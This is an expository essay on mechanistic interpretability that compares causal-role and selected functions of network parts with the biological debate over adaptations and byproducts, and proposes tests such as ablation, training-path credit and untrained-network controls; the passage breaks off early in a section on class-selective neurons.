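# Telling functional mechanisms from incidental byproducts in trained neural networks

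## What it means for part of a network to have a function

Mechanistic interpretability researchers study the internal parts of trained neural networks to explain how the networks produce their outputs. They often report what a part does, such as a neuron that detects curves in images or a component that copies names from earlier in a text, and then say what the part is for. Such claims are ambiguous in the same way as biologists' claims about organs. "The heart is for pumping blood" may mean that pumping is what the heart contributes to a living body, or that animals have hearts because hearts pump. Both are true of hearts, so the ambiguity rarely does any harm. For a part of a neural network, one can be true and the other false, and most of the usual evidence bears only on what the part contributes.

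### How training shapes a network

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. An image or a stretch of text enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies its input by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function before it passes the new numbers on. These intermediate numbers are activations, and a unit that produces one of them is a neuron. The weights begin at random values. Training then changes them to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are. In a language model, the loss measures how badly the network predicts the next word.

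The usual method is gradient descent. For every weight the training program works out the slope of the loss, ∂L/∂w, which is how fast the loss would rise if that one weight rose and all the others stayed where they are. It then moves every weight a small step downhill:

new w = old w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In practice, the program computes each slope from a small random sample of the training data and repeats the step many thousands of times. Many training methods add weight decay, which steadily shrinks every weight towards zero.

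Training adjusts each weight according to its effect on the loss, so in a sense it keeps what helps. But this rule doesn't remove what does nothing. If the gradient for a weight is zero throughout training and there is no weight decay, the weight keeps its random initial value. Large networks also have many settings of the weights that reach the same low loss, and the starting point and path of training determine which one it reaches. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, calls the resulting preference implicit regularization and proves the simplest case, which is that in a linear problem with more unknowns than equations, gradient descent that starts from zero and reaches a solution reaches the one closest to zero. Some properties of a trained network therefore depend on where training began.

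### Features, attention heads and circuits

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer adds to this stream. An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes how much information to take from each earlier token, then adds the weighted mixture to the stream. Attention layers usually alternate with layers of ordinary neurons, which work on one token at a time.

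Heads and neurons are components, places where computation happens. A feature is a property of the input, or the direction or unit in the activations that represents it. In the simplest case, a feature is a fixed direction v, and its value on a given input is the dot product of v with the activations. Components and features need not correspond one to one. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that neurons, parameters and attention heads often don't correspond to any single functional role. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that carries out one behaviour. Zhao's definition also requires that the subset suffice to reproduce the behaviour under stated interventions. The induction circuit is a well-known example, which continues repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text and A has just appeared again, the circuit predicts B.

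### How researchers support a claim about a part

The weakest kind of evidence comes from a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read some property off a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output, and they would use probes only to generate hypotheses.

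Ablation goes further. The researcher removes a component's activation, or overwrites it with zero or an average, and looks at what happens to the output. Activation patching is a subtler version, which replaces an activation with the one the same component has on another input. Suppose m scores the behaviour, say by the margin with which the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one. The researcher runs a clean input, a corrupted input that removes the behaviour, and then the corrupted input with one activation copied over from the clean run. The share of the behaviour that the copy restores is

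(m patched − m corrupted) / (m clean − m corrupted)

A value near 1 means the activation carried the information that the corruption destroyed. Patching detects only differences between the two inputs. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of copying activations from "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is". The output may shift from Paris towards Rome, which helps locate where the network represents the country, but the experiment does not show where it represents that the answer is a city, because that is true of both prompts.

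In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations and observes how the output changes. Zhao treats ablation as evidence that a part is necessary on the inputs tested, and steering as evidence that it is sufficient in a given context. Both methods can push activations outside the range that occurs in ordinary use.

Even a clean ablation result may not establish what a head does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates causal relevance from causal role, since a behaviour may depend on a head while several accounts of what the head does predict the same drop when it is ablated. The paper proposes stating the operation in advance and deriving from it which later quantities should change and which should not. A researcher who does all this well knows what a part does in the finished network. Why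 training produced it is a separate question, and researchers usually run these experiments only after training is over.

### Two senses of "function"

The philosopher Robert Cummins gave the classic account of function as present contribution in *Functional Analysis* (1975). A part of a system has the function of doing F when it can do F there and an adequate analysis of something the whole system can do appeals, in part, to that ability. For example, the heart functions as a pump relative to an analysis of how the circulatory system transports food, oxygen and wastes, regardless of the heart's history. We call this causal-role function.

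A part also doesn't have to be necessary to have a causal-role function. Cummins observes that the left kidney has the function of removing waste from the blood, although a person with a healthy right kidney could do without it. Similarly, if ablating part of a network changes nothing, that doesn't show that the part has no function.

Cummins holds that an analysis is worth having to the degree that the abilities it appeals to are simpler than the ability it explains and different in kind from it, so that the explanation depends substantially on how the parts are organized. This answers the objection that his account counts too many things as functions. The heartbeat explains why the noise of the circulatory system throbs, for example, so throbbing audibly might seem to be a function of the heart. But that analysis only explains a noise by the noises that make it up, so it has little value.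 The same standard is useful for networks. A neuron that adds a little to the score for "dog" contributes to the answer "dog", but its contribution explains almost nothing. A head that records which token came before, together with another that searches for a match, explains an ability that neither has alone. Craver's *Role functions, mechanisms, and hierarchy* ties such functions to a part's place in the spatial, temporal and hierarchical organization of a mechanism, which is roughly what a circuit diagram shows.

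The other sense goes back to Larry Wright's 1973 paper *Functions*. For Wright, the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. Heart sounds fail this test, since no animal has a heart because hearts make sounds. Likewise, the selected function of part of a network is the contribution to lowering the loss that explains why training produced or kept that part.

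Cummins argued that, outside the world of artefacts, what a part does cannot explain why it is there. What hearts do is causally irrelevant to the heart's presence, just as the length of a building's shadow is irrelevant to the building's height. Such an explanation works only when a designer has put the part in place for a reason. This objection looks weak when applied to gradient descent. Nobody places the parts of a network by hand, but the effect of each weight on the loss is a term in the rule that sets the weight's next value. However, the rule uses the slope of the loss at the current moment, which can differ greatly from what a part contributes once the rest of the network has developed around it. Gradient descent also adjusts a single network, whereas natural selection works on a population, and this affects how far biologists' tests for adaptation apply to networks.

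### Parts without a selected function, and parts that are not there

A byproduct is a part or property that exists because of something else, such as the architecture, the optimizer or another part. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *LCA*, trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which some pixels are never on. The architecture links every pixel to every first-layer neuron, so even these dead pixels have weights, which cannot change the training loss. These weights are the main reason around 20 per cent of the network's parameters had no effect in a typical training step.

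A vestige is a part of a network that once helped lower the loss and persists after it has stopped doing so. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) studies small transformers whose first-layer heads lowered the loss early in training through their direct connection to the output. By the end of training, cutting that connection reduced accuracy by 0.01 per cent, to 99.98 per cent. The heads may still supply the second layer with inputs it uses, and only their direct connection to the output is vestigial.

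A co-opted part arose for one reason and later came to serve another use. Cummins imagines a stone that fell from a ruined building onto a mosaic, where local people have told the time by its shadow for centuries. Lan and colleagues created a similar case when they trained a ResNet, a standard image classifier, on small photographs with its last layer frozen at its random starting values. Every class score still depended on those values, so the earlier layers learned to use them. Millikan (2021) counts the biological versions, exaptations and useful spandrels, as kinds of Cummins function. This seems right for the frozen layer too, because it has a causal role and no selected function.

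A method artefact is a finding that comes from the tool or the data and matches no computation in the network. For example, some methods highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a classifier's decision. According to Sharkey and colleagues, Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that some of these methods give results that depend on neither the model nor the process that generated the data. A researcher may find such an image persuasive and still learn nothing from it about the network being studied.

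Parts of a network with different origins may behave differently on new inputs and under further training. In the dead-pixel example, an image with a speck in an unused corner would pass through weights that no training example had shaped, so their effect on the answer would be arbitrary. If training continued with weight decay, those weights would shrink towards zero because nothing in the training data would counteract the decay, while training would maintain the weights that do useful work. Weight decay can also remove larger structures. Small networks that learn arithmetic-like operations often memorise their training examples first and only much later, rather suddenly, get unseen examples right, which is called grokking. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes one such network in which a general solution formed well before the sudden improvement. Performance on unseen examples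 stayed flat until weight decay led the network to lose the memorised solution. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) reports that the change took significantly longer with less weight decay. An observer who found both solutions before the change, and knew only that both fitted the training data, would have had no basis for predicting which would last.

### Three measures of what a part is worth

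An obvious first measure is the ablation effect, the rise in loss when a researcher removes the part from the trained network. It estimates how much the trained network depends on the part.

The retraining effect is the rise in final loss when a network is trained from the start without the part. The researcher either deletes the part or uses a penalty to keep it from forming (suppression during training). This estimates whether anything else could have done the same job. The result can differ widely from the effect of removing the part after training. Hu and colleagues cite a similar difference in zebra finches, where briefly silencing a brain region immediately disrupted the bird's song, but permanent damage to the same region caused only a temporary deficit.

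Path credit looks at the history itself. Lan and colleagues call their version Loss Change Allocation, or LCA. In each training step, weight i receives the amount

Aᵢ = (∂L/∂wᵢ) × (change in wᵢ)

where L is the loss on the whole training set. A negative amount means that the weight's movement helped to lower the loss, and a positive amount means that it hurt. A weight that does not move gets nothing, and neither does one that moves where the slope is zero. Summed over all weights and steps, the amounts should equal the total change in loss, so the measure hands out exactly as much credit as there is to hand out.

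That holds only for very small steps, because the slope changes as the weight moves. For the ResNet, the simple formula overstated the total fall in loss more than tenfold. Lan and colleagues therefore average the slope at the beginning, middle and end of each step, in the proportions 1, 4 and 1, and take shorter steps where needed. This reduced the error for the ResNet to about 0.03 per cent.

### An example with two weights

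The three measures can disagree even in the smallest possible case. Take a "network" with two weights whose sum ought to be 1:

L = ½(1 − w₁ − w₂)²

If training starts at w₁ = 0.2 and w₂ = 0, the initial loss is ½ × 0.8² = 0.32. The slope is −(1 − w₁ − w₂) for both weights, so gradient descent always moves them by equal amounts and the difference between them stays at 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step raises each weight by 0.08, to 0.28 and 0.08. Under the simple LCA formula, each weight contributes −0.8 × 0.08 = −0.064, for a total fall of 0.128, but the loss actually falls by 0.1152. Using the averaged slope, −0.72, gives −0.0576 for each weight and the correct total.

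Training ends with the weights at 0.6 and 0.4, which sum to 1 and still differ by 0.2. This is the solution nearest the starting point.

| | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Final value | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Ablation cost (weight set to zero) | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Retraining cost | 0 | 0 |
| Path credit (fall in loss) | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Measured by ablation, w₁ matters more than twice as much as w₂. Neither matters if the network is retrained after one is removed, because the remaining weight grows to 1. They matter equally under path credit, because each weight rises by 0.4 while the slope shrinks steadily from 0.8 to 0. Each therefore receives a credit of 0.4 times the average slope of 0.4, which is 0.16.

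w₁ seems more important only because of how the weights were initialized. Swapping the starting values also swaps how much the loss rises when each weight is ablated. If both weights start at zero, both end at 0.5, and removing either raises the loss by 0.125. If "removing" a weight means returning it to its starting value instead of setting it to zero, removing either weight in the original run raises the loss by 0.08. Training added 0.4 to w₁, and the other 0.2 was there by chance. That 0.2 is now useful, which makes it a small example of a co-opted part.

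None of the three numbers is the true importance of a weight. Ablation effects do not add up, since removing both weights raises the loss by 0.5, while the increases from removing each separately sum to 0.26. The zero for retraining leaves out that a single weight needs about twice as many steps to reach zero loss. Path credit depends on the route training takes. If training had moved w₁ alone until the loss reached zero, w₁ would have received the whole 0.32.

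### The same disagreements in real networks

Singh and colleagues found much the same pattern in their transformers, which had eight heads in the second layer. Removing the strongest of these after training lowered accuracy by about 1 per cent, and removing any other one did almost nothing. Training with any one of the eight as the only active head still led to near-perfect performance, but took longer. They suggest that the extra heads may help the network learn faster. If so, a head could have a selected function that can't be detected from ablation or from the final loss after retraining.

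When path credit was summed over all of training, the last layer of the ResNet consistently hurt across ten runs, meaning that changes to its weights raised the loss. Yet the network needs that layer, since setting it to zero would give every class the same score. Freezing the layer at its initial random values improved training, as its LCA score would suggest. Lan and colleagues suspected that the layer hurt because its weights, which swing back and forth during training, lagged behind those of other layers. To test this, they lowered the layer's momentum, a setting that makes each update depend partly on earlier ones, so that it acted on fresher information. The layer went from hurting to helping, almost in proportion to the change, and neighbouring layers began to hurt instead. A bad LCA score may thus reflect an optimizer setting more than what the part computes. Scores for single steps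 are even noisier, since on average only 50.66 per cent of the ResNet's parameters helped in a given step.

LCA also gives credit to individual weights, but the parts that interest researchers are seldom single weights. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) extends LCA to any direction in weight space and to single training examples. Its method, POLCA, multiplies the slope of the loss along a direction by the distance that training moved along it, then adds a correction for curvature. In a model that learned to add three-digit numbers, grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves recovered the positions of the digits, and POLCA curves recovered the skill of carrying as well. This comes closer to giving credit to something with a recognisable role, but a direction in weight space is still not a feature, which is usually a direction among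 the activations. A researcher who wants to know why training produced a particular feature has to connect the two.

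## How biologists tell adaptations from byproducts, and what carries over

Biologists have argued for more than a century about how to distinguish what a part of an organism does from why it exists, and they usually lack the historical record that would settle the question. An adaptation is a trait that exists because natural selection favoured it for what it did in earlier generations. Other traits exist for other reasons, even if they are now useful. The best-known statement of the difference is *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), in which Gould and Lewontin accused evolutionary biologists of treating nearly every trait as an adaptation.

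### The argument from the spandrels

The central dome of St Mark's Cathedral in Venice rests on rounded arches. Where two arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. A dome on four arches leaves four such spaces whether or not the builders want them. The mosaicists used these existing spaces for pictures of the four evangelists, each with a man below him who pours water from a pitcher into the narrowing corner. The pictures fit so well that a visitor might mistakenly think the builders shaped the spaces to display them.

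Gould and Lewontin think biologists often get this order backwards. These biologists divide an organism into traits and explain each as the best design for some task. When that explanation fails for one part, they call the part a compromise that serves the whole. Even the division into traits can mislead. The human chin results from two growth fields in the jaw, so treating it as a separate trait leads to the wrong account of its origin.

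When an adaptive explanation of a trait fails, biologists usually replace it with another, so the failure rarely counts against the practice of explaining traits as adaptations. They once thought that the zigzag edges of some clam shells strengthened the shell, and later that they worked as sieves. Gould and Lewontin allow that the newer explanation may be right, but they object that biologists always look for another purpose when one explanation fails.

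Their most detailed case is a study of mountain bluebirds. David Barash put a stuffed male near two nests while the resident males were away, once before the females laid eggs and twice afterwards. The returning males were aggressive towards the model and their mates the first time, and much less so later. Barash concluded that males guard against rivals while a rival could still father the chicks. But the males may have been less aggressive later because they recognised the model. Barash didn't test this by showing a male the model for the first time after the eggs were laid. When other researchers repeated the study on eastern bluebirds, the males never attacked their mates. The researchers suggested that replacement females might be scarcer in that species, which made both results consistent with selection.

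Gould and Lewontin list five alternatives to the usual kind of explanation:

1. Chance alone can fix a trait. A new mutation with a selective advantage s has a probability of only about 2s of spreading through a population. If s is 0.01, chance eliminates 98 out of 100 such mutations.
2. Selection may have acted on something else, and the trait came with it.
3. Selection and adaptation can come apart. A mutation that doubles the number of eggs will spread even if no more offspring survive. Conversely, many corals suit the local current because the current shaped them as they grew.
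4. Several solutions may be equally good. *Cerion* land snails on windy coasts develop white, thick, squat shells by 12 different combinations of growth pathways, and history determines which one a population has.
5. A part may have been there already when the organism found a use for it, as with the spandrels.

Networks have similar cases, such as the dead-pixel weights, whose values are due only to chance, and the frozen last layer, which the other layers learned to use.

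### What the defenders replied

The philosopher Daniel Dennett disputed the opening example in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). He argued that the spandrels are adaptations, because builders could have filled the corners under the dome in several ways and chose this one largely for its looks. Robert Mark replied that Dennett had overlooked the technical reasons for the shape. The biological argument doesn't depend on who is right about the spandrels, but the exchange shows that the claim "the architecture forced it" also needs evidence, including when it is made about a transformer.

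Dennett also argued that biologists who dismiss a trait as useless have often underestimated natural selection. An example in *Adaptationism and the Logic of Research Questions* (Lloyd, 2015) supports him. Ordinary tree frogs and glass frogs are both green, which hides them among leaves. Glass frogs produce the colour differently, and researchers who looked for a reason beyond visible camouflage found that glass frogs reflect infrared light, as leaves do, while ordinary tree frogs absorb it. The range of glass frogs matches that of pit vipers, which hunt by infrared.

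The biologist Ernst Mayr defended the search for functions by its results, saying that without it physiologists might still not know what the thymus or the pituitary does. He also argued that biologists should accept chance as the explanation for a trait only after every selective explanation has failed, because one can show that selection would have favoured a trait but nobody can prove that it arose by chance. John Maynard Smith, who applied game theory to evolution, thought criticism of adaptationism had been healthy because it forced adaptationists to provide evidence for their stories, but he still saw adaptationism as the core of biological thinking.

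Adaptationists have defended different positions, and Godfrey-Smith (2001), in *Three Kinds of Adaptationism*, separates three. Empirical adaptationism holds that selection is so powerful, and so little constrained, that one can largely predict the outcome of evolution from selection alone. Explanatory adaptationism holds that apparent design is the great problem of biology and that selection solves it, even if selection is rare. Methodological adaptationism is the advice to look for adaptation first. None implies another. For instance, Richard Dawkins can accept that selection explains perhaps 1 per cent of genetic change at the molecular level and still say that this is the 1 per cent that matters.

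An interpretability researcher can likewise expect most of a network's structure to be accidental and study the few circuits that explain its abilities. But then she has no reason to assume that the next feature she finds is part of one of those circuits.

Lloyd's main concern is the advice to look for adaptation first. A biologist who asks "What is the function of this trait?" can answer only by naming a function, and if one candidate fails, there is always another to try. If the question is instead which factors account for the trait, the biologist can also answer that it is a byproduct and look for evidence of that. For example, male and female embryos share a body plan until hormones begin to differentiate them in the eighth week of pregnancy, and nipples are an adaptation in females. These facts directly support the explanation that male nipples are a byproduct, without anyone having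 to refute every imaginable use for them. Lloyd makes a similar argument about female orgasm, drawing on 35 studies. She says her critics could not see this evidence because they treated "byproduct" as a null hypothesis, which is what remains when adaptive explanations fail.

The philosopher William Bausman thinks that Lloyd's framework is too limited to describe methodological adaptationists, and that she condemns them for being something they are not. Even if he is right about biologists, her point about questions applies well to interpretability. A researcher who asks "What does this attention head do?" assumes that the head does something worth naming.

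### Kinds of evidence for adaptation

George Williams put the burden of proof on those who claim an adaptation. In his 1966 book *Adaptation and Natural Selection*, he called adaptation "a special and onerous concept that should not be used unnecessarily" (quoted in Lewens, 2008, *Adaptation*). His example was a flying fish, which must return to the water soon after leaping out or die. Gravity brings it back, so biologists don't need an adaptation to explain its return.

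To meet the burden, Williams looked for precision, economy and efficiency, since chance seldom produces a complicated structure that closely suits a task. The anteater's tongue, which can be 25 inches long and reaches deep into ant nests, is a good example. But the corals also fit their surroundings well, even though selection did not produce that fit directly.

A more exact method is to work out the best possible trait and measure how close the real one comes. Biochemists have called the enzyme triosephosphate isomerase catalytically "perfect" because it works about as fast as molecules can reach it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* describes a stricter procedure from Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober, who compare a selection-only model with one that adds other factors, such as chance or genetic constraints. If the selection-only model predicts the measurements accurately,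 fits different individuals equally well and gains little from the additions, selection is a sufficient explanation. After an extensive search of the literature, Orzack and Sober found only four analyses with the necessary data.

Convergence is also evidence of adaptation, because a trait that evolves separately in unrelated lineages probably solves a problem they share. Mites, flies and beetles that feed on short-lived fungi have separately evolved females that reproduce while still larvae and are eaten from the inside by their offspring. Generations therefore follow each other very quickly. However, the adults' juvenile form has also evolved repeatedly in these groups, and Gould and Lewontin regard it as a byproduct of selection for fast reproduction.

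A trait can also recur across species because their bodies are built in similar ways. A V-shaped pattern occurs in the ribs, colours and minerals of shells in all groups of molluscs. The palaeontologist Adolf Seilacher argued that it comes from the way shells grow and is mostly useless. Some clams with the coloured version live buried in sediment, where it can't be seen. In a few species the pattern has a use, and in one of these, whose colours imitate its surroundings, it also varies much less between individuals. This suggests measuring variation as a further test, since selection tends to narrow the variation in a trait that matters. Related species may also share a trait because they inherited it from one ancestor, so ten such species don't amount to ten independent pieces of evidence.

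Selection conserves parts that already work. Mutations alter all DNA, but selection removes many harmful ones, so important sequences change more slowly than unimportant ones. Geneticists can see this within a single gene by comparing base changes that alter the protein with those that don't.

A null model predicts what would happen without selection on the trait. Among adults of one warm-blooded species, brain size typically scales as body size to a power between 0.2 and 0.4, and biologists, including Gould, had tried to explain why this was useful. Russell Lande then showed from breeding experiments that selecting mice for body size alone produces a power of 0.35, so the usual pattern probably needs no separate explanation.

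Finally, biologists distinguish a trait's current use from its origin. In 1982 Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the word *exaptation* for a trait that selection did not build for its current use. Feathers are the standard example, since they may have evolved for insulation before any bird flew. The front legs of *Tyrannosaurus* are a harder case. The animal may have used them to push itself up from the ground, but its ancestors had longer ones, and Gould and Lewontin suspect they shrank as a side effect of changes in the growth of the head and hind legs. Biologists can test that hypothesis by measuring how the parts scale together in related species. Guesses about how the animal used its front legs are harder to test.

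### ENCODE and the 80 per cent

The largest recent dispute over these criteria was about human DNA. In 2012 the ENCODE project, a consortium that maps biochemical activity along the genome, reported on 1,640 data sets from 147 cell types. It called a stretch of DNA functional if it encoded a defined product or showed a reproducible biochemical signature, such as binding to a protein. By this definition, 80.4 per cent of the genome was functional in at least one cell type. DNA that cells copy into RNA made up 62 per cent of the genome by itself, though protein-coding sequences make up just over 1 per cent. Ewan Birney, who led the analysis, predicted in Discover's *ENCODE* that the 80 per cent would probably become 100 per cent once researchers had examined every cell type.

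Critics replied that activity can easily occur without function. Scientific American's *Friction over Function* explains that a region can bind proteins without affecting health, and that the genome contains a lot of DNA left behind by viruses. The 2015 paper *An Evolutionary Classification of Genomic Function* likens ENCODE's reasoning to saying, after a car has hit a pedestrian, that the pedestrian's function is to dent the hood.

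Dan Graur and colleagues made the quantitative objection in *On the Immortality of Television Sets* (2013). If 80 per cent of the genome is functional but selection preserves less than 10 per cent of it, then at least 70 per cent has functions that no mutation can damage. In *Is junk DNA bunk?* (2013), Doolittle imagined applying ENCODE's methods to species with much larger genomes than ours, such as the lungfish. If the methods found about as many functional elements in a lungfish as in a person, most of the lungfish's DNA would be junk by ENCODE's own measure. If they found far more, lungfish might be more complex than people, or might spread the same functions over more DNA, or ENCODE might be counting things that biologists would not normally call functions.

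*On causal roles and selected effects* (Doolittle and Brunet, 2017) traces the dispute to the two senses of "function". This may be too generous to ENCODE, because a reproducible signal doesn't establish function in either sense. By Cummins's standard, binding a protein is a function only if it helps explain something the cell or the body can do.

Estimates from conservation are far lower, at 3 to 15 per cent in the earlier studies cited by *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* (2020) and 8.2 per cent in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (2014). Mattick and Dinger (2013), in *The extent of functionality in the human genome*, object that such estimates are circular. To judge whether a sequence changes slowly, geneticists need a baseline that changes freely. They often use DNA from transposons, sequences that copy themselves around the genome, on the assumption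 that it does nothing. Mattick and Dinger add that regulatory DNA can change a good deal and keep working. These objections are reasons to treat 8.2 per cent as uncertain and perhaps too low, but they don't justify inferring function from activity. Measuring activity can also miss functions as well as exaggerate them. The 2014 study found about 70 million conserved bases, over a quarter of its total, outside the regions that the usual methods had labelled.

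The missing control was a comparison with DNA that has no evolutionary history. Pearson (2022) lists it in the lecture slides *When do Scientists Change their Minds?* as the "Random Genome experiment", in which researchers put random DNA into cells, run the same measurements, and see how much of it looks functional. *Genomic indicators of gene function* (2026) states the principle behind it, that junk is the null hypothesis and researchers have to demonstrate function. Lloyd's warning still applies, because failing to find a function is weak evidence that there is none.

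A feature that activates reliably on some kind of input is much like DNA that reliably binds a protein. A researcher still has to find out whether the network uses the feature, and whether training produced it because of that use.

### Saphra's import

Naomi Saphra's essay *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), published in the online magazine The Gradient, brought this reasoning to interpretability. The title refers to studying only the finished network and ignoring how it developed. Saphra borrows several possibilities from biology. A structure may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or a side effect, like junk DNA. It may depend on something that formed earlier, as complex eyes depended on simple light sensing. Structures may also compete, as when an animal with a keen sense of smell comes to rely less on its sight.

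Language models may contain vestiges because their behavior changes during training. Early on, they behave roughly like tables of short word sequences, and they show grammatical patterns only later. A part that helped with the early strategy could remain after the strategy changes.

In one of Saphra's examples, researchers found that words close together in a sentence's grammatical structure also have similar representations, and took this as a sign that the model represents the structure. But "football" and "match" may have similar representations merely because they often occur together. Saphra thinks the training history helps distinguish these explanations. Models learn local patterns first, and learn longer-range ones more easily when they can build them from short familiar phrases, as one would expect if they really combine phrases into larger units.

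She also describes a mistake her own group nearly made. Text classifiers trained from different random seeds (the numbers that fix a run's random choices) fell into distinct clusters, which handled new kinds of input differently. The group suspected that some runs became trapped in the worse cluster, but those runs might only have been slower, and might have joined the better cluster with more training. Saved checkpoints showed that models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it over time, though some others did cross to the better one. The group could not have distinguished between the two explanations from the final models alone.

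Saphra proposes that researchers repeat any analysis of a trained network on several earlier checkpoints. The developers of Pythia and MultiBERTs, two families of language models, have made such checkpoints public. She doesn't think this is always necessary, since a researcher can learn from the final model alone that a neuron responds to some property. She also doesn't think it is always enough, since a causal claim requires an intervention. That seems right, because a structure that appears just as the loss falls may have caused the improvement or may be a side effect of whatever did.

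### From criteria to tests

Each kind of biological evidence suggests something to try on a network.

| Evidence in biology | Test on a network | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of proof (Williams) | Specify a byproduct explanation in advance and test it too | Failing to find a function doesn't prove there is none |
| Complex fit to a task | Compare activations with the quantity the task requires | The data can produce a match that the network never uses |
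| Comparison with an optimum | Use a task whose best solution is known | Different mechanisms can give the same output |
| Convergence | Train with other seeds, then other architectures | Runs share data and design, as related species share ancestors |
| Conservation | Damage the part, continue training and see if it returns | Another part may take over the work |
| Null model | Run the same analysis on an untrained network | Training has side effects of its own |
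| Present use and origin | Track the part across checkpoints; suppress it during training | Suppression may damage something else |

A researcher tracking a part of the network across training checkpoints should measure how strongly the part is present at each one and how much the loss rises when she ablates it. If the ablation effect is large early on and disappears while the part remains, the part is probably a vestige. If the part exists well before it contributes to the behaviour in question, co-option is more likely. An ablation effect near zero throughout suggests a byproduct, unless other parts of the network compensate for the ablation.

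To suppress a structure, she needs a number S that measures how strongly it has formed, and then trains the network on

L + λS

where L is the ordinary loss and λ sets the strength of the penalty. She compares L, without the penalty, to its value in normal training. If the network learns just as well and as quickly, it didn't need the structure. But that doesn't make the structure a byproduct, as the example with two weights shows. If L gets worse, the penalty may have interfered with something else that the network needed, so it helps to have a comparison run with an equally strong penalty on an unrelated structure.

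Replication across seeds shows whether a structure depends on the network's random starting point, but it can't show that the structure is useful. Seilacher's shell pattern recurs in all groups of molluscs because they build their shells in similar ways, and networks with the same architecture could share a useless structure for the same reason. If a structure appears under every seed but vanishes after an architecture change that leaves the loss as low as before, the old architecture was probably responsible. If it appears in very different architectures trained on the same data, the task is the more likely explanation. The amount of variation between runs may also be informative, because a structure constrained by the loss should vary less than one that isn't.

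An untrained network is the closest thing to the random genome as a control. It has the full architecture but random weights, so training cannot have produced anything the analysis finds in it. If a method scores 0.8 on the trained network and 0.7 on the untrained one, at most the 0.1 difference is evidence about what training did, and even that may be a side effect of training. The researcher can narrow it down by training another copy on shuffled data, which keeps the optimization process but removes the patterns the network would normally learn.

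Researchers can compare a network with an optimum only on simple tasks, because nobody knows the formula for the best predictions on ordinary English text. On simple tasks, though, the comparison can be very precise. Suppose a network predicts the flips of a biased coin, and every bias is equally likely beforehand. After h heads in n flips, the best estimate of the chance of another head is (h + 1)/(n + 2), so after 7 heads in 10 flips it is 8/12, or about 0.67. A researcher can check whether the activation along any direction tracks this estimate, then change that activation and see whether the prediction changes as the formula requires.

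### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

These comparisons assume that training resembles natural selection closely enough for biologists' methods to carry over. The two processes differ in some ways, since gradient descent adjusts a single network instead of selecting among competing ones.

New variation also arises differently. As Godfrey-Smith notes, an advantageous gene doesn't become more likely to arise because it would be advantageous. Mutation has to produce it first, and then chance will probably eliminate it. In gradient descent, usefulness affects which changes arise more directly, because every change is aimed at lowering the loss. But gradient descent follows only the current slope, so a part that would be very useful once complete may never form if its early stages don't help.

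Whether this matters depends on why one wants to call training a form of selection. Justin Garson's generalized selected effects theory allows functions to arise without reproduction. Under this theory, a part's function is what it did in the past that led to its being reproduced, or merely retained, over other members of a population. Garson developed the theory largly with synapses in mind, since a growing brain keeps or loses connections depending on their activity. He still requires that members of the population affect one another's chances of being reproduced or retained. Without this requirement, hard rocks on a beach would have the function of being hard, because they outlast soft ones.

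Parts of a network sometimes meet this condition. In grokking, the network loses the memorised solution and keeps the general one, which looks like differential retention. Most of training doesn't work this way, because gradient descent reshapes a part step by step rather than selecting among rival parts. On a strict reading of Garson, then, some parts of a trained network have selected functions, but many useful parts don't.

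Whether training can confer functions matters to philosophers because of teleosemantics, a family of theories according to which what an internal state represents depends on the function it acquired through selection or learning. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière use such a theory to argue that states inside some language models can refer to things in the world, most clearly in models fine-tuned on human preferences. Their argument would fail if training could not confer functions.

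The population requirement seems less important for explaining why a part exists, because gradient descent can satisfy Wright's account without rivals. It matters more for the tests of conservation and convergence. Biologists observe both in existing populations and lineages, but a single training run provides neither, so researchers have to create them by damaging parts and training further or by training many networks.

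Researchers who study neural networks have two advantages over biologists, though both have limits. Biologists must infer what selection favoured, whereas the training objective is written in the code. Biologists can also rarely repeat an evolutionary history, but a researcher can restart training from the same random seed, change one thing and compare the results. For a language model, however, the code specifies only that the network should predict the next word, not which regularities in billions of words make a particular feature worth having. Developers also often train a model in several stages with different objectives, so a part may have formed because of one stage and persisted because of another. Repeating the training of a large language model can cost as much as training it the first time, so most reruns use small models. A researcher who wants to apply the results to a large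 model has to generalize from the small ones, as a biologist might from one species to its relatives.

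## Class-selective neurons in image classifiers

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as cats or lorries. Researchers have found neurons in trained classifiers that activate strongly for one class and only weakly for the others. It seemed natural to suppose that a classifier uses its cat neurons to recognise cats. Neuroscientists had long described brain cells by what makes them fire, and David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel won a Nobel Prize for work of this kind on vision. A neuron that stands for cats is also much easier to think about than a pattern spread over thousands of neurons.

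Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, think this appeal led researchers to assume too much. The images that activate a neuron most may not represent its usual behaviour, and the neuron may not handle any separate part of the task. They borrow an example of a neuron that responds to random static. A program that searches for the image that most activates this neuron may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like static.

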